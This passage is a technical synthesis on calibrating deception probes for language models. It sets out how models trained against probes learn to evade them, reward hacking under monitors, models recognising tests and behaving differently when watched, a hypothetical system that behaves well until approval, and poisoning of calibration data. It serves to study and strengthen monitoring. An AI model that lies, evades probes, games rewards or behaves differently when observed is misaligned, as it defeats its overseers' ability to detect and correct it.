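Cooney and colleagues kept only those lies from their own models where the model's written reasoning showed that it knew its statement was false, and they checked some of the models on unfamiliar tasks. They point out that this verification is circular, because showing what a model believes is itself a form of lie detection. Test models can therefore provide only lies that researchers can detect in some setting. A list built from these lies omits those that nobody can yet verify, which may have quite different activations.

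How researchers train a test model also affects what they find inside it. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, built 61 small models with harmless quirks, such as false beliefs about baking or a preference for Italian food. They used seven training methods and matched the models within each family for how often they showed the quirk. Tools that read activations still succeeded far more often on some versions than on others. Mixing the quirk into the model's original training data, which is closer to how a real flaw might arise, often made it harder to find. So did training a new model on the outputs of one that already had the quirk.

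Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) tested 19 of these models in *How to train your model organism* and found that many had lost general abilities. One of the reading tools worked better on models that had stayed closer to the original, as measured by general knowledge, quality of conversation and natural-looking reasoning. So damage from training can make a test model harder to read than a realistic one, while Szablewski and colleagues' results suggest that artificial training often makes it easier. These studies didn't test deception probes, but if the same holds for such probes, a threshold based on test models could be too high or too low for the model in use, and the operator wouldn't know which.

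## When the probe and the model adapt to each other

An operator who can't predict how a model will respond to a probe can wait for the response and recalibrate on the lies it then produces. The model may respond to the new threshold too, and the operator may have to recalibrate again. Mahrous and Di Pietro studied what conformal prediction can guarantee once such a loop has settled. Their results depend on how strongly the predictor affects the data. A weak effect increases the amount of data needed, and a strong enough effect rules out any general guarantee.

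### Performative prediction

A prediction is performative if using it changes the data it predicts. A bank's lending rule, for example, affects who gets a loan and therefore who later defaults. Juan Perdomo and colleagues formalized this idea in 2020. Deploying a predictor f produces a distribution of cases D(f), which may differ from one predictor to another. A predictor f\* is stable if no other predictor has a lower average loss on D(f\*), the data that f\* itself produces. Retraining on those data would therefore give f\* again.

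The running example shows how a loop can settle. The gap between the means starts at 4 and the threshold at 2.355. Suppose training against this threshold lowers the deceptive scores by 1, and they fall by another 0.5 for each unit the operator then lowers the threshold. In each round, the model responds to the current threshold, and the operator then recalibrates on fresh lies for a 5% miss rate.

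| Round | Threshold | False alarms | Mean deceptive score after the response | Miss rate after the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.355 | 0.9% | 3 | 26% |
| 2 | 1.355 | 9% | 2.5 | 13% |
| 3 | 0.855 | 20% | 2.25 | 8% |
| 4 | 0.605 | 27% | 2.125 | 6% |
| Equilibrium | 0.355 | 36% | 2 | 5% |

Each response is half the size of the one before, so the scores fall by 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 in total. The miss rate is above its 5% target in every round and reaches it only at equilibrium. If each unit drop in the threshold lowered the scores by 0.75, they would fall by 4 in total. An equilibrium would still exist, but the monitor would flag 95% of honest cases there, making the guarantee vacuous. If each unit drop lowered the scores by 1, they would fall by 1 in every round and never settle.

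### Coverage at equilibrium

Mahrous and Di Pietro measure the strength of the reaction with a number L. The data are L-sensitive if, for any two predictors f and g,

TV(D(f), D(g)) ≤ L · d(f, g)

where TV is total variation distance and d is some chosen measure of distance between predictors. In their lending example, a loan changes a person's chance of default by λ, and the density of applicants at any credit score is at most B. Moving the cut-off affects only the applicants whose decision flips, so L is λB.

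Their transfer theorem has a short proof:

1. Fix a predictor f̂, deploy it, collect fresh labelled cases from D(f̂) and calibrate on them. For new cases from D(f̂), coverage is at least 1 − α.
2. If f̂ is within a distance ε of the stable predictor f\*, then D(f̂) and D(f\*) are at most Lε apart. By the total variation bound, coverage on D(f\*) is at least 1 − α − Lε.

With L = 0.5 and ε = 0.02, the loss is at most one percentage point. The theorem lets an operator first retrain until the predictor is close to equilibrium, then calibrate as a separate step.

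As long as f̂ stays in use, however, the cases come from D(f̂), and step 1 alone gives the full guarantee without any condition on L. Step 2 matters when retraining continues toward equilibrium while the operator keeps the old prediction sets. Step 1 also assumes that the data depend on the predictor but not on the conformal threshold. In the loop above, the model responds to the threshold, so the threshold has to count as part of f. Calibration then changes f, and the data just collected are out of date.

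*Performative Risk Control* (2025) deals directly with this case by looking for the most aggressive threshold that keeps the expected loss below a limit when the threshold itself shifts the data. Mahrous and Di Pietro object that controlling a loss doesn't in general produce prediction sets with a coverage guarantee. This matters little for a monitor, because if the loss is 1 for a missed lie and 0 for a caught one, its average over deceptive cases is the miss rate.

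The two methods also define sensitivity differently, as *Performative Risk Control* limits how much the expected loss changes with the threshold, rather than how much the whole distribution changes. An operator could use such a limit to move the threshold in small steps. In the loop above, the model's response adds at most 20 percentage points to the miss rate per unit change in the threshold. If an operator calibrates for a 4% miss rate on current lies and moves the threshold by no more than 0.05, the miss rate therefore stays at or below 5% after the model responds.

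### Two environments that look the same

Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that when L is at least 1, no method can guarantee both coverage at equilibrium and an informative prediction set in every L-sensitive environment. Their proof uses two environments that are nearly identical at every predictor but have opposite equilibria.

All cases have the same features, and the label is 0 or 1. The predictor is a single number θ between 0 and 1, the predicted probability that the label is 1. For a small number δ, the true probabilities are

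- environment A: θ + δ, but never more than 1 − δ
- environment B: θ − δ, but never less than δ

With δ = 0.001, a prediction of 50% makes the true probability 50.1% in A and 49.9% in B. The true probability changes by at most as much as θ does, so L = 1 in both.

Retraining sets θ to the observed frequency of label 1. In A this raises θ by δ each round until it reaches 1 − δ, and in B it lowers θ until it reaches δ. At equilibrium, nearly every label is 1 in A and 0 in B. The only informative set with high coverage is then {1} in A and {0} in B, so a method can be both valid and informative only if it can distinguish A from B.

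For any fixed δ, the operator could tell A from B with enough data. But the theorem covers all environments, so for any sample size n there is a pair whose δ is too small to detect reliably. With δ = 0.1/n, the total variation distance between everything the operator could observe in A and in B is at most about 0.45, whichever predictors the operator tries, so no method can reliably output {1} in one and {0} in the other. In simulations with δ = 0.5/n and at least 5,000 samples, the method Mahrous and Di Pietro tested returned both labels more than 99.7% of the time.

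The theorem is a worst-case result, so a particular model with L above 1 may respond in a way that causes no trouble. It also covers only the equilibrium. An operator who deployed θ = 1 and never retrained would see label 1 with probability 1 − δ in both environments, and {1} would be a valid, informative set in each. An operator who doesn't need to keep retraining can therefore sometimes have a guarantee that no method can provide at equilibrium.

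### What feedback costs in data

When L < 1, a guarantee at equilibrium is possible under further conditions, but feedback magnifies estimation errors. Suppose the true probability at prediction θ is a + Lθ in one environment and a + δ + Lθ in another. The stable predictions are a/(1 − L) and (a + δ)/(1 − L), which differ by δ/(1 − L). With L = 0.9, if the true probabilities differ by one percentage point at every fixed prediction, the stable predictions differ by ten.

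Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so cutting it by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as much data. In general, the cost of a given accuracy grows in proportion to

1/(1 − L)²

which is 4 at L = 0.5, about 11 at L = 0.7 and 100 at L = 0.9. Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that no informative method can do better than this, apart from logarithmic factors. They match the rate with an algorithm that retrains repeatedly, averages the later predictors and then calibrates on fresh data. It needs a loss function with well-behaved curvature. A second algorithm works with less regular losses, but its cost grows as 1/(1 − L)³.

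They checked the rate in simulations where the outcome was a normally distributed number whose mean rose by L for each unit of θ. With a 90% coverage target, the number of samples needed to come within two percentage points was about

107/(1 − L)² + 97

for values of L up to 0.7. This gives 204 samples without feedback, 525 at L = 0.5 and about 1,290 at L = 0.7. The increase at L = 0.5 is a factor of 2.6 rather than 4, because part of the cost doesn't depend on feedback. In another simulation, they deployed predictors at various distances ε from equilibrium. As long as Lε was no more than 0.3, coverage depended almost entirely on that product and stayed above the limit in the transfer theorem.

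Their most realistic experiment used data on loan applicants from a public credit-scoring competition, with simulated attempts to manipulate the score. Intervals calibrated on the original applicants fell well below 90% coverage as manipulation grew stronger. Retraining and calibrating on fresh data kept coverage close to 90%, but the intervals were much wider. The applicants were real but their responses followed a formula, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works when responses don't follow one.

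### Whether L = 1 is a real boundary

The value of L depends on how one measures the distance between predictors. In the two-environment proof, the predictor is a probability, so predictions and data share a natural scale. If θ is measured in percentage points instead, L falls from 1 to 0.01. This doesn't make the two environments any easier to tell apart, so a value of L below 1 isn't enough for a guarantee. Mahrous and Di Pietro choose the measure of distance in advance, and their positive results add conditions on the loss function, so those results must depend partly on these conditions.

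There is no obvious way to measure the distance between two probes. Suppose two linear probes have weight vectors of length 1 at an angle of 23°, and training the model against each probe produces distributions of lies that are 0.5 apart in total variation. The Euclidean distance between the weight vectors is 0.4, so L is at least 0.5/0.4 = 1.25. If we instead measure distance by the angle in degrees, we can conclude only that L is at least 0.5/23, or about 0.02.

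A more meaningful quantity is the ratio of how far the next predictor moves to how far the current one moves. Both distances have the same units, so the ratio doesn't depend on the choice of units. In the loop example, the ratio is 0.5, and the loop settles because this is below 1. The corresponding L is about 0.2, with thresholds measured in standard deviations of the score. L is still about 0.4 when the ratio reaches 1 and the loop stops settling, so an operator would be wrong to take L < 1 as a sign of safety.

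Mahrous and Di Pietro use a ratio of this kind, ρ = Lβ/γ, for their faster algorithm, where β and γ are upper and lower limits on the curvature of the loss. The quotient β/γ has no units, so ρ still changes with the units of L. An operator would do better to estimate the ratio directly by changing the probe slightly, updating the model, refitting the probe and measuring how far the probe moves.

### Refitting a probe on an updated model

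In each round of the loop for a deception probe, a developer updates the language model while probe f is in use, collects labelled lies and honest statements from the new version, and refits the probe. D(f) is the distribution of those labelled cases. Once the probe has nearly stopped changing, the operator calibrates on a final batch.

To estimate L, a developer could train two copies of the model from the same starting point against slightly different probes, then use a classifier to identify which copy produced each lie. If the classifier has accuracy A on equal numbers of lies from each copy, the total variation distance between the two distributions is at least 2A − 1. Dividing 2A − 1 by the distance between the probes gives a lower limit on L. But the theorem requires an upper limit, which no finite set of experiments can supply because L is a maximum over all pairs of probes.

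The loop also needs many rounds and many labels. Mahrous and Di Pietro's simpler algorithm uses log n / log(1/L) rounds, rounded up, plus a final batch for calibration. With 10,000 labelled cases, this means 14 rounds and batches of 666 cases at L = 0.5, or 88 rounds and batches of 112 at L = 0.9. To bound misses, all 112 cases in the final batch would have to be lies, and they would barely support a 1% limit. The operator would also need verified lies from a new version of the model every round, and Cooney and colleagues had trouble verifying lies even from models they had trained to lie.

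An equilibrium may not exist either. Suppose a model's lies can leave traces along two directions in its activations, the probe can read only one direction at a time, and training removes whichever trace the probe reads. When the probe reads the first direction, training leaves the lies visible only along the second. Refitting moves the probe to the second direction, and the next update makes the lies visible along the first again. This cycle repeats forever without settling on either probe.

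The theory also assumes that the model's response depends only on the current probe. But earlier training has lasting effects on a language model's weights, so its response may also depend on earlier probes. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, report evidence of such carry-over. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on tasks with loopholes and used monitors to discourage it from exploiting them for reward, which is called reward hacking. In runs where the training monitor's accuracy fell by 43%, the accuracy of three monitors that the model had never trained against fell by 30% to 34%. These monitors were language models reading the text, but a sequence of refitted probes could have the same problem.

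The model that training produces also depends on chance. On the easiest version of a coding task, six of ten runs without a monitor learned to exploit the loophole, although the runs differed only in data order and other random choices. If the same probe can lead to different models, D(f) is not a single distribution. Averaging over runs would define one, but an operator deploys a single model and needs a guarantee for that model.

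### Watching a model and training on its score

If a probe's verdicts never reach the model's training or inputs, D(f) is the same for every probe. L is then zero, and the operator can calibrate once. The probe may still fail because of changes unrelated to feedback.

*Performative Prediction* (2023) distinguishes two ways for a deployed predictor to achieve a low loss: learning, which fits the predictor to the current data, and steering, which changes the data so that the loss is lower. A probe used only for monitoring can achieve a low loss only through learning. Training the model on the probe's score also steers the model, possibly toward honesty. But if the model learns to evade the probe, steering raises the loss because the probe makes more mistakes than it did on the old data.

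A probe that seems to be used only for monitoring can still influence training. Cundy and Gleave note that if human labellers see an alarm based on a probe, and the model then learns from their labels, the effect is the same as building the probe into training.

In Cundy and Gleave's experiments, a probe flagged possible lies during labelling. The scheme assigned a score of 1 to a truthful answer, 2 to an undetected lie and −1 to a detected one. If the detector caught a random share p of lies, a lie would score 2 − 3p on average, so honesty would score higher whenever p exceeded one-third. Yet a detector that caught 57% of lies still produced the mostly deceptive model described earlier, which had learned to tell lies that the detector missed. The miss rate on earlier lies is therefore a poor guide to how many lies the detector will miss once the model can adapt to it.

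Whether training produced honesty or evasion depended on three conditions:

- When the model learned from its own attempts, it became mostly deceptive if the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies. Higher detection rates generally produced honest models.
- When it learned from a fixed set of answers, which left little room to explore, it lied in fewer than 25% of cases at realistic detection rates.
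- With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty for moving away from the original model brought lying close to zero, while a weak one left about 90% of answers as undetected lies.

The bound on misses can become invalid even when training makes the model much more honest. Training with a detector that caught 95% of lies made lying rare, but the lies that remained after this kind of training were very likely to evade the detector.

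To test whether the average error rate is the right thing to measure, Wong and colleagues compared real monitors with simulated ones that made errors at random, leaving no pattern for the model to exploit. Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy prevented reward hacking at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. Two monitors with the same certified miss rate can therefore have very different effects in training. In a task where the model wrote short biographies, a probe that had missed 32% of bad cases in its training data missed about 70% of those that emerged as the model learned to exploit the reward.

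They also varied how training used the probe. When training lowered the reward for flagged answers, the models first shifted to text that the probe already scored low, and later their activations on the same text changed too. When training discarded flagged answers instead, activations on the same text did not change, though some models still learned to exploit the loophole. Larger penalties suppressed reward hacking more but tended to cause more evasion in the activations.

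Another option is to run the probe on a frozen copy of the original model that reads the new model's text. Updates to the new model can't change the copy's activations on a fixed text, so the new model can evade the probe only by changing what it writes. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used this arrangement at Goodfire to reduce Gemma 3 12B's false claims. The complete system cut them by 58%, but only 10 of those percentage points came from the model becoming more accurate on its own. The rest came from the model correcting or withdrawing claims that probes had flagged as doubtful. Cundy and Gleave also ran their probe on the original model's activations, and their models still evaded it, so a frozen copy doesn't prevent evasion by itself.

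### The dispute over training on probes

Critics of training on probes mainly fear losing an independent check. *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, a 2026 forum post, states the objection as a general rule that optimizing a model against a technique for reading its internals eventually degrades the technique. A developer who trains only on a model's behavior can still look for problems in its written reasoning or its activations. If training also uses the activations, a probe may detect no problem either because the problem is gone or because training has hidden it from the probe.

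Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and co-authored the study by Wong and colleagues, defends research on the practice in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. He argues that all training optimizes an imperfect measure of what developers want, and that only experiments can show whether internal measures are worse than behavioral ones. Some goals, such as acting well for the right reasons, may be easier to specify using the model's internals. He also doubts that the check is as valuable as critics assume, because nobody yet has a lie detector he would trust. A commenter on the post replied that companies tend to adopt a useful method unless someone has already shown that it causes concealment, which wrongly puts the burden of proof on critics of the method.

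Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposes training models with tools that need few resources, such as probes, and testing the finished models with different, more resource-intensive tools. The company acknowledges that its solutions are still hypothetical and that tools relying on the same assumptions could fail together. It also reports that its probe could still detect false claims in the trained model. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the miss rate at the old threshold stayed the same. Checking that would require a new calibration set.

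Researchers also disagree about how easily ordinary training teaches a model to evade probes. FAR.AI argues in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2025) that evading a probe should be harder than evading a monitor that reads only text, because models need their internal representations to do their work and training usually puts less pressure on activations than on outputs. Wong and colleagues' results partly support this, since their models changed their text before their activations. But the activations did eventually change, even though the only pressure was a lower reward for flagged answers.

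Nanda is most concerned about probes that developers refit regularly during training. After training against a frozen probe, a developer can probably fit a new one that works. Refitting every hundred steps or so penalizes each new representation as soon as a probe can read it, and could produce a model that no simple probe can read. A commenter saw no special reason to expect the next refit to fail if a refitted probe had worked after one change in the model's representations. Nanda answered that repeated refitting penalizes readability itself much more strongly.

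Mahrous and Di Pietro's method depends on repeated refitting, which is comparatively safe if the probe is used only for monitoring and the model changes for other reasons. If the probe's score is part of the reward, the cycle of training and refitting may settle only when no probe the developer can fit distinguishes lies from honest statements. Coverage would then be valid at equilibrium, but the guarantee would be vacuous.

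## When the model can tell calibration from use

A bound on misses can fail even if the probe works well and the model never learns to evade it. The bound covers only lies that come from the same process as the calibration lies, and operators usually collect those in tests. Tests can differ from real use in three ways:

- Researchers usually tell the model to lie or stage a scene that invites it, and the lies a model tells for its own reasons may have different activations.
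- A model that recognizes a test may not lie in it.
- Even if the model tells the same lies in both settings, its activations may reflect its recognition of the test, which can change the score.

### Instructed and spontaneous lies

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews seven evaluations of strategic deception. Most used explicit prompts or strong guidance, and the review considers it an open question whether the results apply to models that deceive without instruction. In the tests by Hollinsworth and colleagues, too, the agents with covert side tasks had instructions to pursue them.

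*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compares instructed and spontaneous lies in Llama 3.1 70B. For instructed lies, the prompt told the model to invent something or leave something out. For spontaneous lies, the prompt only gave the model an incentive to deceive, and another language model judged whether it had. Probes trained on instructed lies had an AUROC of 1.000 on new instructed lies, but at best 0.918 on spontaneous ones. Probes trained on spontaneous lies had an AUROC of 0.981 on spontaneous lies and 0.999 on instructed ones.

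In the running example, an AUROC of 0.918 corresponds to a gap of about 2 between the means. Suppose the gap is 4 for a model's instructed lies, and the operator calibrates on them for a 5% miss rate. If the gap is 2 for its spontaneous lies, the monitor misses 64% of them, even though the model isn't trying to hide. Luikham studied only one model, in scenarios that another model wrote, so the size of the drop may not be typical.

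A probe may do worse on spontaneous lies because it has learned to detect the instruction. In a control experiment in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), probes read activations over inserted replies that didn't state the value in question, so there was no lie to detect. The probes could still identify which instruction the model had received. The paper recommends fitting probes on both compliant and deceptive contexts when labelled deceptive examples exist.

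Lies also differ by type. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) analyzes 2,000 probes and reports that matching them to a type of deception raised the average AUROC by 0.108. On one dataset, the AUROC rose from 0.374, which is worse than guessing, to 0.697. An operator can match probes only to types of deception that someone has thought of in advance.

The setting in which an operator questions the model can matter as much as the type of lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer enterprise customers toward a fictional cloud provider and to deny having this goal. It behaved normally with free-tier users. At a 2% false-alarm rate, their probe flagged 94% of the denials to enterprise customers but only 2% of those to free-tier users. They suggest the model's free-tier persona may in some sense believe it has no hidden goal. If so, the probe made no mistake, but an operator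 who tested only the free tier would have learned nothing about the lies to enterprise customers.

### Staged scenes and real beliefs

A model responding to a staged scene may not be lying at all. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* discusses a test prompt that casts the model as a secret service agent who has reason to hide a security incident from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered as if it were writing fiction, describing the agent's rigid posture and steady voice. When the researchers asked it who had probably written prompts like this one, it often guessed an AI safety researcher, but it rarely did so for prompts from real applications.

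An actor who says something false on stage isn't trying to mislead the audience. If the model treats a calibration scene as a performance too, its activations may lack whatever accompanies a real attempt to deceive, and a threshold set from those activations may not work for real deception.

A prompt can also change what the model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to make Gemini say otherwise. They concluded that the prompt had probably changed its belief about its own identity. If so, its claim to be Qwen was sincere and doesn't belong in a set of lies.

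### How well models recognize tests

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) measured evaluation awareness by showing models transcripts and asking whether each came from a test. The benchmark has 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. The 12 models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older models.

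Some of this ability may reflect writing style. Li and colleagues found that which model wrote a real-use transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in how test-like it seemed. All the judges rated transcripts by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. Mixing transcripts from different models in a benchmark can therefore change which judge appears most aware.

The UK AI Security Institute found that models recognized its tests much less often when it made them more realistic. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, summarized tasks from records of the institute's staff working with Claude Code, a coding agent, and ran them again in a simulated environment. When asked which of two transcripts came from the simulation, most models did worse than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time.

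Models were much better at recognizing a test when the simulated task gave them a chance to sabotage AI safety research, and they often cited the high stakes in their reasoning. Souly and colleagues therefore separate recognition driven by the environment, such as an implausible tool response, from recognition driven by the task. A better simulator reduces only the first kind. Recognition driven by the task does little harm if the same tasks are equally common in use, because the model would suspect a test there too.

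*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) reports the largest difference. When asked to classify its own transcripts, GPT-5.2 identified 98.9% to 100% of traditional tests as tests, depending on the type, and mistook 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations for tests. In its reasoning, it mostly cited obvious features such as exam-style questions.

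These results imply minimum total variation distances between transcripts from tests and from real use. If a detector flags a share a of tests and b of real conversations, the distance is at least a − b. If it has an AUROC of A, or picks the test from a pair with accuracy A, the distance is at least

1 − √(2(1 − A))

| Comparison | Detection | Minimum distance, about |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated and real coding sessions | 62% of pairs correct | 0.13 |
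| Mixed tests and mixed real use | AUROC 0.76 to 0.89 | 0.31 to 0.53 |
| Traditional tests and ChatGPT traffic | At least 98.9% of tests, 5.38% of real use | 0.94 |

The probe's scores for lies may still differ much less between calibration and use. But an operator who calibrates on traditional tests can't argue that the scores must be similar because the transcripts are.

All these figures come from asking the model directly. Li and colleagues treat such results as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, if it answers honestly, which nobody has tested. In the sabotage scenarios, Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned unprompted that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases, or 17.1% when it could reason in writing first. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5% and 36.3%. A model may also recognize a test without mentioning it.

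### Running out of lies

A model that is honest whenever it recognizes a test gives the operator very few lies for calibration. Suppose it lies in 2% of the exchanges it takes for real use. If it mistakes 1.1% of tests for real use, the highest rate in OpenAI's results, then 10,000 tests produce about two lies. Collecting the 99 lies needed for a 1% bound would take about 450,000 tests.

Those 99 lies might still be a poor sample. The model would have told them in the tests it found most believable, and Souly and colleagues found that models are especially good at recognizing high-stakes scenarios as tests. The calibration set would then contain mostly minor lies.

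If the results contain no lies, the operator might take them as a sign that the model is honest. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much evidence such results provide. After 520 independent tests with no harmful output, the odds that the true rate is 1% rather than 0.5% fall by a factor of about 14, but the odds that it is 0.1% rather than 0.05% fall by a factor of only 1.3.

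Even this assumes that the model doesn't react to being tested. Kaur notes that if the model adopts a single strategy once it infers that it is being tested, all the tests combined can reveal no more than that strategy. A safe model and a dangerous one that both behave well during tests would produce the same results, however many tests the operator ran.

Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models they tested, but they point out that they might have missed a model that sabotages research only when it is confident that nobody will catch it.

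### A limit on what approval can promise

Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, turns this concern into a theorem. It applies to any test, including one that adapts to the system's behavior or makes random choices, under these premises:

1. Until approval, everything the evaluator observes has exactly the same joint distribution as it would for a sound system.
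2. The system can tell when it has approval. Nobody inspects its behavior afterward or withdraws the approval.
3. After approval, the system causes a harmful event with probability v in each trial. A sound system would do so with a smaller probability p.
4. The test approves sound systems with probability at least 1 − γ.

Over H trials after approval, the expected number of harmful events then exceeds that of a sound system by at least

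H(v − p)(1 − γ)

In the proof, the test can't distinguish the waiting system from a sound one, so it approves both with the same probability, at least 1 − γ. Once approved, the waiting system adds v − p expected events in each of the H trials.

Suppose a test approves 95% of sound systems, and approval covers 10,000 exchanges. A sound model tells a harmful lie in 0.1% of exchanges, and the waiting model does so in 2%. The expected excess is

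10,000 × (0.02 − 0.001) × 0.95 ≈ 180 lies

A longer test doesn't reduce this number if it approves the same share of sound models and the approval still covers 10,000 exchanges. Even a test that rejects half of all sound models would reduce it only to 95.

The theorem doesn't contradict the test's own error guarantee. Such a guarantee might limit the chance of approving any system whose rate of harmful events stays above 1% throughout the test. The waiting system's rate is below 1% during the test, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it. A conformal bound has the same limitation.

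Singh's first premise requires a model that will misbehave later to match a sound one in everything the evaluator observes. This is demanding, and it might be harder to satisfy when the evaluator reads activations, because the two models have different weights and may have different activations even while both behave well. A probe that could detect a dormant tendency to lie would therefore make the premise false. The free-tier result is discouraging, however, because the probe flagged only 2% of denials while the hidden behavior was inactive.

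The first premise also doesn't hold exactly for models that sometimes mistake tests for real use, although evidence from their mistakes may accumulate slowly. The second premise fails if the operator keeps observing the model after approval and can withdraw it.

### Recognition in the activations

The probe's scores can differ between tests and use even when the model tells the same lies in both. Suppose recognizing a test raises the scores of lies by 1 in the running example. Lies then score 1 lower in use than at calibration, which raises the miss rate from 5% to 26%. If recognition lowers the scores by 1 instead, the miss rate in use falls to 0.4%, but 9% of honest statements cause false alarms.

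Some evidence suggests that activations carry a signal that could distinguish calibration from use. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which linear probes distinguished tests from real use in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. In other experiments they cite, altering the activations along directions related to test awareness changed safety-relevant behavior.

It is less clear what these probes detect. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B to distinguish benchmark questions from real users' prompts. Rewriting the real prompts as benchmark questions made the probe classify 94.5% of them as tests. The probe also classified an entire set of conversational test items as real use. Rewriting real prompts in a formal academic tone had almost no effect, so the probe seemed to respond to rigid templates such as multiple-choice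 options.

Devbunova then trained a probe on tests and real prompts in both formats. It classified only 7.2% of the reformatted real prompts as tests and recognized all the conversational test items. The probe could therefore separate the two groups in either format using the model's activations, although other differences between the source datasets may have contributed.

A difference in format between calibration and use can damage a conformal guarantee as much as real awareness of being tested, because either can change the probe's scores. But the difference in format is easier to fix, since the operator can write the calibration cases in the formats users choose.

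An operator can also look for such effects without labelled lies, by comparing the probe's scores on honest test statements with its scores on ordinary traffic, most of which is presumably honest. A clear difference would be a reason to distrust the threshold. Finding none would be weaker evidence for trusting it, since the model's recognizing a test might affect only the scores of lies.

### Calibrating on real traffic

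The most direct remedy is to take calibration cases from real use. If the model is already in service, the operator can sample its conversations. Williams and colleagues simulate deployment for models that aren't yet in service. They take real conversations with an earlier model, remove personal details, cut each conversation off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply.

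Simulated deployment largely removes the cues that reveal a test. The table compares real ChatGPT conversations with traditional tests on three measures. On each measure, the rate in simulated deployment was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real use.

| Measure | Real use | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|
| Model classifies the transcript as a test when asked | 5.38% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) |
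| Model reasons about how others oversee or grade it | 0.12% | 0.84% to 76% |

In this comparison, GPT-5.2 continued conversations it had begun. Before a release, the new model has to continue an older model's conversations, which may be easier to recognize. When Li and colleagues had models rewrite up to the last nine messages of a conversation, the original model's style still affected how much the conversation seemed like a test.

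Real traffic also solves most of the problem for false alarms. Suppose 0.1% of conversations contain lies, and the operator sets the threshold to flag the top 1% of all conversations without labelling any. Even if every lie scores below the threshold, the false-alarm rate is only 1.001%, because so few conversations contain lies.

Another advantage of recent traffic is that the model is unlikely to have trained on it. *Toward a Theory of Evaluability* (Talwar, 2026) studies evaluators who see only a model's outputs on examples the model may have seen in training. They can estimate the model's performance reliably only if a few distinct inputs make up most of the real distribution. Questions to a transit company's chatbot might meet this condition, but long and varied conversations probably don't.

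Simulated deployment can underestimate or miss failures even when the prompts are real. Williams and colleagues predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real environments. Past traffic also can't include situations that a more capable model will be the first to face. And a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of one million.

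### Why labels remain the obstacle

The bound on misses requires examples that someone has identified as lies. To find 99 of them, an operator would need about 280,000 conversations at the actual rate of the fake searches, or 5.8 million at the predicted rate. Only another model can read that many, and Williams and colleagues used GPT-5 to label theirs.

When a behavior is rare, even an accurate grader produces mostly false positives. If it catches every fake search but wrongly flags one honest conversation in 1,000, about 74% of the conversations it labels as lies are honest. Calibrating on these labels in the running example, with a gap of 4 and a 5% target, lowers the threshold to about −1.5, and the monitor then flags 93% of honest statements. In the institute's sabotage tests, every transcript that a model grader flagged and the researchers checked by hand was a false positive.

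Human review of the flagged cases can't recover lies that the grader missed. Williams and colleagues gave their graders the model's full written reasoning to detect misaligned behavior, but they warn that detecting strategic deception often depends on that reasoning revealing the model's intent, and that future models may reason less openly. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out that labels based only on written reasoning classify deception as honest whenever the reasoning doesn't mention it.

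Suppose half of a model's lies are visible in its reasoning, with a mean probe score of 4, and the other half are not visible, with a mean score of 2. If the operator calibrates on the visible lies with a target miss rate of 5%, the monitor misses 5% of the visible lies and 64% of the others, or 34% overall. A later check against labels from the same grader would still show a 5% miss rate.

In a test on public chat data, graders predicted how often misalignment would occur only slightly less accurately when they couldn't see the written reasoning, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. This suggests that graders can estimate some rates from the visible conversation alone, but it doesn't show that they can identify individual lies that leave no visible trace.

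### When someone has altered the calibration data

Some conformal methods still work when an adversary has altered the calibration data, an attack called poisoning. Zargarbashi and colleagues assume the adversary has changed at most a fixed number of cases, either by moving their features within a given radius or by changing their labels. They then find the most cautious threshold that any original dataset within these limits could have produced.

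To bound misses, the operator ordinarily sets the threshold at the k-th smallest score among the calibration lies. If an adversary may have changed up to m of those scores by any amount, the operator uses the (k − m)-th smallest instead. Raising m low scores can raise the k-th smallest score, but it can't raise the (k − m)-th smallest above the k-th smallest of the unaltered scores.

With 999 lies and a 1% target, k is 10. To protect against four altered scores, the operator uses the sixth smallest score as the threshold, which raises false alarms in the running example from about 4.7% to 6.8%. With ten altered scores, no threshold remains and the monitor has to flag everything. The method therefore tolerates changes to fewer than about 1% of the lies, the same share as the target miss rate. If the adversary can instead raise every score by a limited amount, the operator lowers the threshold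 by that amount.

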